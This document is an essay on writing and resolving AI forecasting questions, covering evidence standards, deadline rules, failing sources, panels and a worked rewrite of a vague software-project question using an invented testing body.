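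In June 2026, Dborin (2026), in *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026*, extrapolated the shrinking open-model lag on Artificial Analysis's main index and found that it would reach zero on December 3. He doubted the result because the average lag across 18 separate benchmarks had stayed almost flat at just under five months. On December 3, Raschka's figure for the best open model's lag was 93 days. Raschka used a different Artificial Analysis index, so this isn't an exact test of the extrapolation, but a forecaster who had assumed a lag of zero would have put the chance of released weights too high.

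## Writing the criterion and settling disputes

After establishing what a forecast is for, a question writer still has eight decisions to make. They are easiest in the order below because the later ones depend on the earlier ones. For example, a writer can't choose who must confirm a result before deciding whether that person will watch a private test or log in to a public service. The right-hand column gives wording for a version of the fire-safety question that asks about a demonstration.

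| Decision | What the writer has to settle | Wording for the hospital question |
|---|---|---|
| Event | What has to happen | A system finds at least 95% of the breaches that inspectors marked in the drawings of three hospitals, with no more than five false alarms per hospital |
| Evidence standard | Whether a demonstration, a paper, released weights or a hosted service is enough | A demonstration, whether or not the public can use the system |
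| Confirmation | Whose word counts | A named fire-safety institute that ran or watched the test |
| Date | Whether the test, the announcement or the confirmation must meet the deadline | The test must end before January 1, 2028, and the institute may report it until March 31 |
| Scaffold | Which software and human help the system may use | Any software, but no help from a person once the test begins |
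| Attempts and cost | How many answers the system may give, and at what price | One list per hospital, for no more than an inspector would charge |
| Limited access | Whether use by chosen outsiders counts | Irrelevant to a demonstration, but not enough for a public service |
| Fallback | Who decides if the source fails | Three named inspectors, with annulment if they can't get the drawings |

One vague word in the description of the event can cause a dispute, even if the rest is carefully written. In June 2026, a $345 million Polymarket question about peace with Iran remained unresolved because the rules required a "permanent" peace and the two sides had reached only an interim agreement (Dina, 2026, *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck because nobody can agree*). Words such as "solve" and "autonomously" can cause similar disputes in questions about AI.

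The Technical AI Forecasting Resolution Dictionary was an attempt to define such words once, for everybody. Its manual, *Guidelines*, recommends including examples and non-examples with each definition. For "without human help", an example might be a system that emails the hospital to ask for a missing drawing. A non-example might be a system whose engineer deletes the false alarms before the inspectors see the list.

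The dictionary also has numbered versions. A forecaster who cites version 0.3.0 keeps that version's definitions even if the editors later change them, while one who cites no version gets the definitions in the latest stable version. The manual recommends linking to archived copies so that a resolver can see what forecasters saw.

A simple rule is to allow an AI the attempts and budget that a person doing the job would get. Ajeya Cotra uses this rule in her predictions about 2026, letting an AI spend about as much on computing as it would cost to pay a person for the task. She doubts that the exact limit matters much, because an AI usually either can't do a task at any realistic price or can do it very cheaply. That seems right for her examples, such as organizing a child's birthday party. The assumption is less safe for a question about a record or a first achievement, since OpenAI spent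 millions of dollars on its proof about fluids.

### An event before the deadline, announced after it

The company Strategy, which owns more than 800,000 bitcoin, had sold none since 2022. Polymarket ran questions on whether it would sell any by various dates. According to Galaxy (2026), a financial company, the rules required a sale by 11:59 p.m. Eastern Time on the date in the question's title. The rules listed Strategy's own information and the public record of bitcoin transactions as the main sources, but did not require anyone to announce the sale by then.

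On June 1, 2026, Strategy disclosed in a regulatory filing that it had sold 32 bitcoin for about $2.5 million between May 26 and May 31. The price of a yes share in the May 31 question jumped from 10 cents to about 80. One trader bought roughly 700,000 shares at about 76 cents each, which would have made him a profit of about $168,000 if the question had resolved yes.

At 1 p.m. Polymarket added a note to the page, ruling out any confirmation that came after the deadline. The price of a yes share fell below one cent almost immediately. Traders twice disputed a proposed answer of no, which sent the question to a vote of UMA's token holders. Holders of 98.6% of the voting power chose no, according to The Block's *Polymarket's UMA vote upholds 'No' outcome on Strategy bitcoin sale market* (2026).

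The best argument for resolving the Strategy market to no is that a question about May 31 can't depend on information that nobody had on May 31. But Polymarket had kept other questions open for late data, as it did when it allowed the US Geological Survey an extra week in the earthquake market. A trader called willo2, who said he had lost $500,000, pointed out that the Strategy market was still taking bets on June 1 and argued that trading should have stopped on May 31 if only a confirmation by then could count, according to The Block's *Polymarket faces backlash over disputed Strategy bitcoin sale market* (2026).

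Under the original rules, "yes" was the better answer, because they depended on when Strategy sold, and its filing gave the dates. Galaxy agreed and called the note a retroactive rule change. Galaxy disclosed that it held "yes" shares, but the original wording still supports its reading.

The versions of the question with deadlines of June 30 and December 31 resolved yes without a dispute, based on the same sale. The missing rule mattered only because the news came one day after a deadline. With AI questions, the news could come months after a deadline, because a developer may keep a result private that long.

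Suppose a forecaster gives a developer a 60% chance of achieving some result within a year, with the same chance every month, and expects the announcement to come three months after the achievement. The forecast is 60% if the question goes by the date of the achievement. If it goes by the date of the announcement, the developer has to achieve the result in the first nine months, and the forecast falls to 1 − 0.4^(9/12), or about 50%. Two people who agree about the technology could therefore differ by ten points because they read the date rule differently.

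Suppose the deadline is January 1, 2028. Tarn's system passes a test on December 18, 2027, Tarn announces this on January 20, and an outside institute confirms it on March 10.

| What the criteria require | Answer |
|---|---|
| A test before the deadline, with no rule about when evidence must appear | Open to the same dispute as the Strategy question |
| An announcement before the deadline | No |
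| A test before the deadline, with an announcement by January 31 | Yes |
| A test before the deadline, with outside confirmation by January 31 | No |
| A test before the deadline, with outside confirmation by March 31 | Yes |

The hospital's head of security should choose a rule based on the date of the test, since an arsonist's opportunity begins when the system exists. A researcher who wants to know when the field will learn of a result should use the date of the announcement, which is also easier to apply.

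A rule based on the test date also needs evidence of that date. Strategy gave its dates in a legal filing, and bitcoin transactions leave a public record. Tarn's test might leave only a file on Tarn's computers, and a company that finished in January would have a reason to backdate the file to December. An outside witness could confirm the date. Without one, Tarn could publish a cryptographic hash (a short code calculated from the results file) in December. When it released the file in January, anyone could recalculate the code and confirm that the file had not changed since December.

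### When the source fails

A well-written question can still be impossible to resolve for lack of data. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which AI agents wrote 1,499 questions about current events and an expert checked a random 100. The expert annulled three, all for lack of data. A US government shutdown had stopped the collection of figures for one question, and the permitted sources had never published the figures needed for the other two.

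Bosse and colleagues estimate from this sample that about 4% of their questions need annulment, compared with a historical rate of about 8% on Metaculus. The comparison favors their system because its questions ran for about three months at most, which left little time for sources to disappear. The estimate also rests on only three cases, so the true rate could be anywhere from 1% to 8%. A writer should expect more failures for questions that run for years, as many AI questions do.

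A source may never give a verdict. The Clay Mathematics Institute's rules give it "sole discretion" to decide whether a proposed solution is complete and whether mathematicians generally accept it. The real-money markets on the 2025 Olympiad relied partly on the committee of the IMO Grand Challenge, which one participant in the challenge's forum considered more or less dead.

The criteria should set a deadline for the source to report, and specify whether the question resolves no or is annulled if there is no report by then. The choice affects the forecast. Suppose an event has a 40% chance of happening, and the source independently has an 80% chance of still working at the deadline. If a missing report means no, the right forecast is 0.4 × 0.8, or 32%. If the question is annulled when the source stops working, the right forecast stays at 40%, because forecasters are scored only if the source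 survives. Resolving no is sensible when the source would almost certainly have reported the event if it had happened. Annulment is fairer when a report may be missing for other reasons.

Papers with Code, a free website that listed the best published scores on thousands of AI benchmarks, shut down in July 2025. Anyone who had named it as the source for the best score at the end of that year needed a replacement. An archived copy of its last list could settle a question as yes if it already showed a score above the threshold, because the best score can't go down. It couldn't settle a question as no, because someone might have beaten the threshold between July and December. A good fallback would have been any paper or named testing organization that reported a score under the same conditions.

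A developer can also change the scale that a question depends on. AI Digest's survey for 2025 asked whether OpenAI would give one of its models a higher risk rating than before in each of four areas. The possible ratings were low, medium, high and critical, and they described a model before OpenAI added safeguards. Epoch AI lists the median forecasts and outcomes.

| Risk area | Change required for a yes | Median forecast | Outcome |
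|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Low to medium | 60% | Yes |
| Model autonomy | Low to medium | 65% | Yes |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats | Medium to high | 30% | Yes |
| Persuasion | Medium to high | 40% | Annulled |

In April 2025, three months after the survey closed, OpenAI replaced the scale with one covering biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Two of the survey's questions could still be settled, because OpenAI had rated its Deep Research system medium for cybersecurity and o3-mini medium for autonomy before the change. In May, Binksmith and colleagues expected the other two to be resolved as ambiguous, since OpenAI no longer rated persuasion and rated the weapons risks differently.

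The weapons question resolved yes. Under the old scale, a model was high-risk if it gave "meaningfully improved assistance" that let someone with basic training create any of the four kinds of threat. Epoch AI's reviewer thinks GPT-5.2 met this standard.

Resolving the question as yes is defensible even though OpenAI had stopped using the old scale. A biological threat alone was enough under the old definition, so a model that gives that much help with biology would have been high-risk for the whole category. But a low rating for biology and chemistry on the new scale could not have established a no, because it would not have covered nuclear and radiological threats.

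A strict resolver could have answered no to the persuasion question, since it asked whether OpenAI would report a high rating and OpenAI never did. The median forecaster, at 40%, would then have received a Brier score of 0.16 for failing to foresee a change of policy. Annulment was better because the company had stopped measuring what the question was about. Resolving the weapons question affected scores more, since the median forecast of 30% received a score of 0.49 and annulment would have left it unscored.

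A writer can prevent part of this problem by linking to an archived copy of the definitions and requiring the resolver to use them. That fixes the meaning of "high", but somebody still has to apply it once the developer no longer does, so the criteria should name that person too. They should also cover ratings that a company gives as a precaution. Coulton (2025), in *OpenAI*, reported that the company was planning as though new models could pose a "high" risk. Such a plan is a reason for safeguards, but it doesn't establish that a model has reached the threshold. A question should therefore specify whether the event being forecast is "OpenAI treats a model as high-risk" or "OpenAI finds that a model meets the high threshold".

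### Fixed rules or a panel

Deciding whether a rating on one scale matches a rating on another takes judgement, and some question writers leave it to a panel. The alternative is to write rules so exact that any stranger applying them would reach the same answer.

Fixed rules take little effort to apply and leave little room for interpretation. The expert who checked questions for Bosse and colleagues needed an average of 13 minutes per question, and their AI resolvers made four errors in 100. The resolvers tended to rely on the short extracts in search results without checking whether the question allowed that source. They also rarely annulled questions, and failed to annul two of the three that the expert thought should close without an answer. AI resolvers suit questions with a clear source, but a person should take over when the source has failed.

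Resolution rules cover only the cases their writer foresaw. The AI Forecasting Resolution Council, a group of volunteer researchers organized by the project Parallel Forecast, offered to settle questions that depend on technical judgement. Its founders gave the example of someone who predicted in 2000 that by 2020 an AI would play Othello better than any person after learning only from games against itself. The methods existed by 2020, but if nobody had built the program, a strict resolver would have to resolve the question as "no". The Council could instead judge whether a team using 2020's technology and a stated budget would almost certainly have succeeded. It could also decide whether results on two versions of a benchmark were comparable, or how much built-in knowledge a system could have and still count as self-taught.

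This would let forecasters answer something close to AI Impacts' question about what a laboratory could build and still receive a score, but they would have to predict the judges as well as the technology. The Council's founders recognized this problem and wanted judges whose opinions would be harder to forecast than the event, so that forecasters would concentrate on the event.

The Forecasting Research Institute asked its expert panel to forecast a future vote by the panel itself. It described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress, then asked what percentage of panelists would choose each description at the end of 2030 as the best match for what had happened. The average expert answered 23% for rapid progress. The institute's report first presented this as a 23% chance that progress would be rapid.

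A critic who writes as titotal objected that the report had confused three questions: how likely rapid progress is, how likely "rapid" is to be the panel's most common answer, and what share of the panel would choose "rapid". The institute had asked the experts only the third question.

In an example from titotal, an expert gives rapid progress a 23% chance. She thinks the panel has a 90% chance of choosing "rapid" if progress is rapid, and a 20% chance if it isn't. Her probability that the panel chooses "rapid" is therefore 0.23 × 0.9 + 0.77 × 0.2, or 36%. This is well above 23% because she thinks progress will probably be slower, and the panel may still choose "rapid" in that case.

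Suppose the question instead asks what share of panelists will pick "rapid", and she expects 90% to do so if progress is rapid and 20% otherwise. The institute scores her by squared error, so her best answer is the average of the two shares, weighted by how likely she thinks each is, which is again 36%. If it used absolute error, her best answer would be 20%, the share she thinks more likely. A colleague who was sure that progress would not be rapid, but expected 23% of the panel to pick "rapid", should answer 23%, which would look the same as a 23% belief in rapid progress.

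Some respondents probably answered the simpler question anyway. The three descriptions filled more than three pages, and at least one panelist, an experienced forecaster, admitted that he had misread the institute's question. The published figure therefore mixes answers to different questions, and nobody can work out the experts' beliefs from it.

The institute corrected the wording in its report. According to titotal, it defended the design on the grounds that people in 2030 may disagree about how fast progress has been, which would make a direct question impossible to score, whereas votes can be counted. Ezra Karger, one of the researchers, added that asking about the panel helps to separate a person's own bias from the evidence, since even someone who will call progress rapid whatever happens can usefully forecast how colleagues will vote. Karger also argued that the error had little effect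 on the report's five main findings, each of which had other support.

A forecast of the panel's vote can't replace a direct answer, though Karger's point about the main findings is fair and it is reasonable to want something that can be scored. Two people may both expect half the panel to choose "rapid", one because she thinks rapid progress has a 50% chance and the other because he thinks the panelists will vote at random. titotal suggested first asking each expert for their own probability, then adding a question about the panel that can be scored. This approach also works for any other AI question that a panel will settle.

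Panels work best on narrow questions. It is easier for five mathematicians to decide whether an AI's contribution to one proof was original than for hundreds of experts to agree on five years of progress across the whole field. Panelists should also have no stake in the answer. According to Galaxy, a *Wall Street Journal* investigation found that in most disputed Polymarket questions, more than half the votes came from the ten largest holders of UMA's token. In about one dispute in five, at least one voter had money on the question.

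The 98.6% vote on the Strategy question mostly shows that voters followed Polymarket's added note rather than judging the question's original rules afresh. Polymarket describes such notes as context that voters should consider, but Galaxy reports that voters treat them as binding and have never overturned one.

Galaxy proposes that each question state from the start whether the event or its confirmation must meet the deadline, and that no later note may change this. It would also bar anyone with a position in a question from voting on it. If a writer finds a gap after people have made forecasts, they can still add a clarification as long as nobody has yet relied on the point it settles. Once the answer depends on the gap, as it did on June 1, annulling the question and returning the stakes is fairer than choosing a winner.

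### One vague question rewritten as three

The question "Will AI complete a week-long software project by the end of 2027?" has most of the faults described so far. It doesn't specify the project, the judge or the standard for "complete", so it might never resolve if read strictly. A looser reading would have it resolved yes in June 2026, when Stripe reported that Claude Fable 5 had done months of programming in a day.

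The obvious existing measure, from the AI testing organization METR, may not be enough. It estimates the length of programming task that a model can finish half the time, based on how long the task takes a skilled person. At the start of 2026 the highest published figure was 4 hours and 49 minutes, for Claude Opus 4.5. Ajeya Cotra expected 24 hours by the end of the year, and noted that METR would have to create new tasks to measure even that accurately. Twenty-four hours is still less than a working week of about 40, and an employer would want more than a 50% success rate.

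The version below uses an invented testing body, the Larch Institute. These terms apply to all three questions:

1. The test is version 1.0 of Larch's set of 20 private software projects. Experienced programmers who were new to a project needed a median of 35 to 45 working hours to finish it.
2. A system passes if it completes at least 16 of the 20 projects. A project is complete if the code passes Larch's hidden tests and two reviewers, who don't know who wrote it, would both put it into use unchanged.
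3. The system may use any tools and scaffold and may compare as many drafts as it likes. It must submit one answer per project without seeing the hidden tests. Nobody may help it after it receives a project, and computing may cost no more than $4,000 per project.
4. Larch must run the test itself or watch the developer run it, and must publish the score by March 31, 2028. A developer's own report is not enough.
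5. If Larch stops testing, three software engineers named on the question page take over its projects and its role, and decide by majority. None of them may work for an AI developer or have a stake in the questions. If they can't obtain the projects, any question still open is annulled.
6. If Larch or the engineers were able to run tests but have published no qualifying pass by March 31, 2028, the answer is no. All times are in Coordinated Universal Time.

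The three questions are:

- *Demonstration.* Will any AI system pass the test in a run that ends before January 1, 2028? The public need not have access to it. A yes to the open-weights question also makes the answer to this one yes.
- *Public service.* Will an AI system pass the test through an ordinary customer account, in a run that ends before January 1, 2028, and be open for at least 30 days in a row before that date to any US business that pays the listed price? Access by invitation does not count, and neither does a place on a waiting list.
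- *Open weights.* Before January 1, 2028, will anyone be able to download, without approval, the weights and scaffold of an AI system that passes the test? Larch may run the test after that date. The license does not matter, and leaked weights count.

The spending limit is $4,000, which is 40 hours of a programmer's time at $100 an hour. The threshold of 16 projects out of 20 allows for a few chance failures. If a system completes each project with 80% probability, independently of the others, it has a 63% chance of passing. That chance is 5% at 60% per project and 96% at 90%. A single project would be a much worse test, because a system that usually fails could pass with one lucky run.

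The next table tries the wording on five awkward cases.

| What happens | Demonstration | Public service | Open weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larch watches Tarn's system pass on December 18, 2027. Tarn announces it on January 20, when only twenty partner companies have access | Yes | No | No |
| Tarn's system submits five answers per project, and at least one of the five is correct on 17 projects | No | No | No |
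| Tarn's service opens on November 20 and passes on November 25. A government order closes it on December 10 | Yes | No | No |
| Tarn publishes its weights and scaffold on December 28, and Larch finds in February that they pass | Yes | No | Yes |
| Larch closes in September. Tarn's service opens on October 1 and stays open, and the three engineers find in November that it completes 17 projects | Yes | Yes | No |

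The December case would have caused a dispute like Strategy's if the terms had not separated the date of the run from the date of the report. In the five-answer case, the system fails for the same reason that AI Digest rejected o3's pass@5 score.

The service that closes after 20 days passes the test but fails the 30-day condition. That condition suits a business that needs to rely on the service, but it rules out any service that opens after December 2. Someone who only wants to know when customers will first get access should remove it.

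Larch can wait until February to test the weights published on December 28 because, unlike a hosted service, they can't change in the meantime. If an outsider had written the necessary scaffold in February, the open-weights question would have resolved no. Without the link between the questions, the open-weights question would resolve yes and the demonstration question no, even though the weights could not have passed unless a capable system already existed.

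Because of that link, a forecaster should never give a service or open weights a higher probability than a demonstration. Forecasts of 60% for a demonstration, 35% for a service and 20% for open weights are consistent, and imply that 58% of successful demonstrations will lead to a service in time (35 / 60). A forecaster can check that figure with the release-lag formula. The probability for open weights can exceed the probability for a service, since a developer may publish weights without running a service.

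The demonstration question would still wrongly resolve to no if a developer built a capable system but refused to let Larch watch it work. Accepting the developer's own announcement would fix this, but it would also let inflated scores count. For a forecast about security, it is better to also accept confirmation from a government testing agency, because a developer that keeps its system from Larch may still have to show it to the government.
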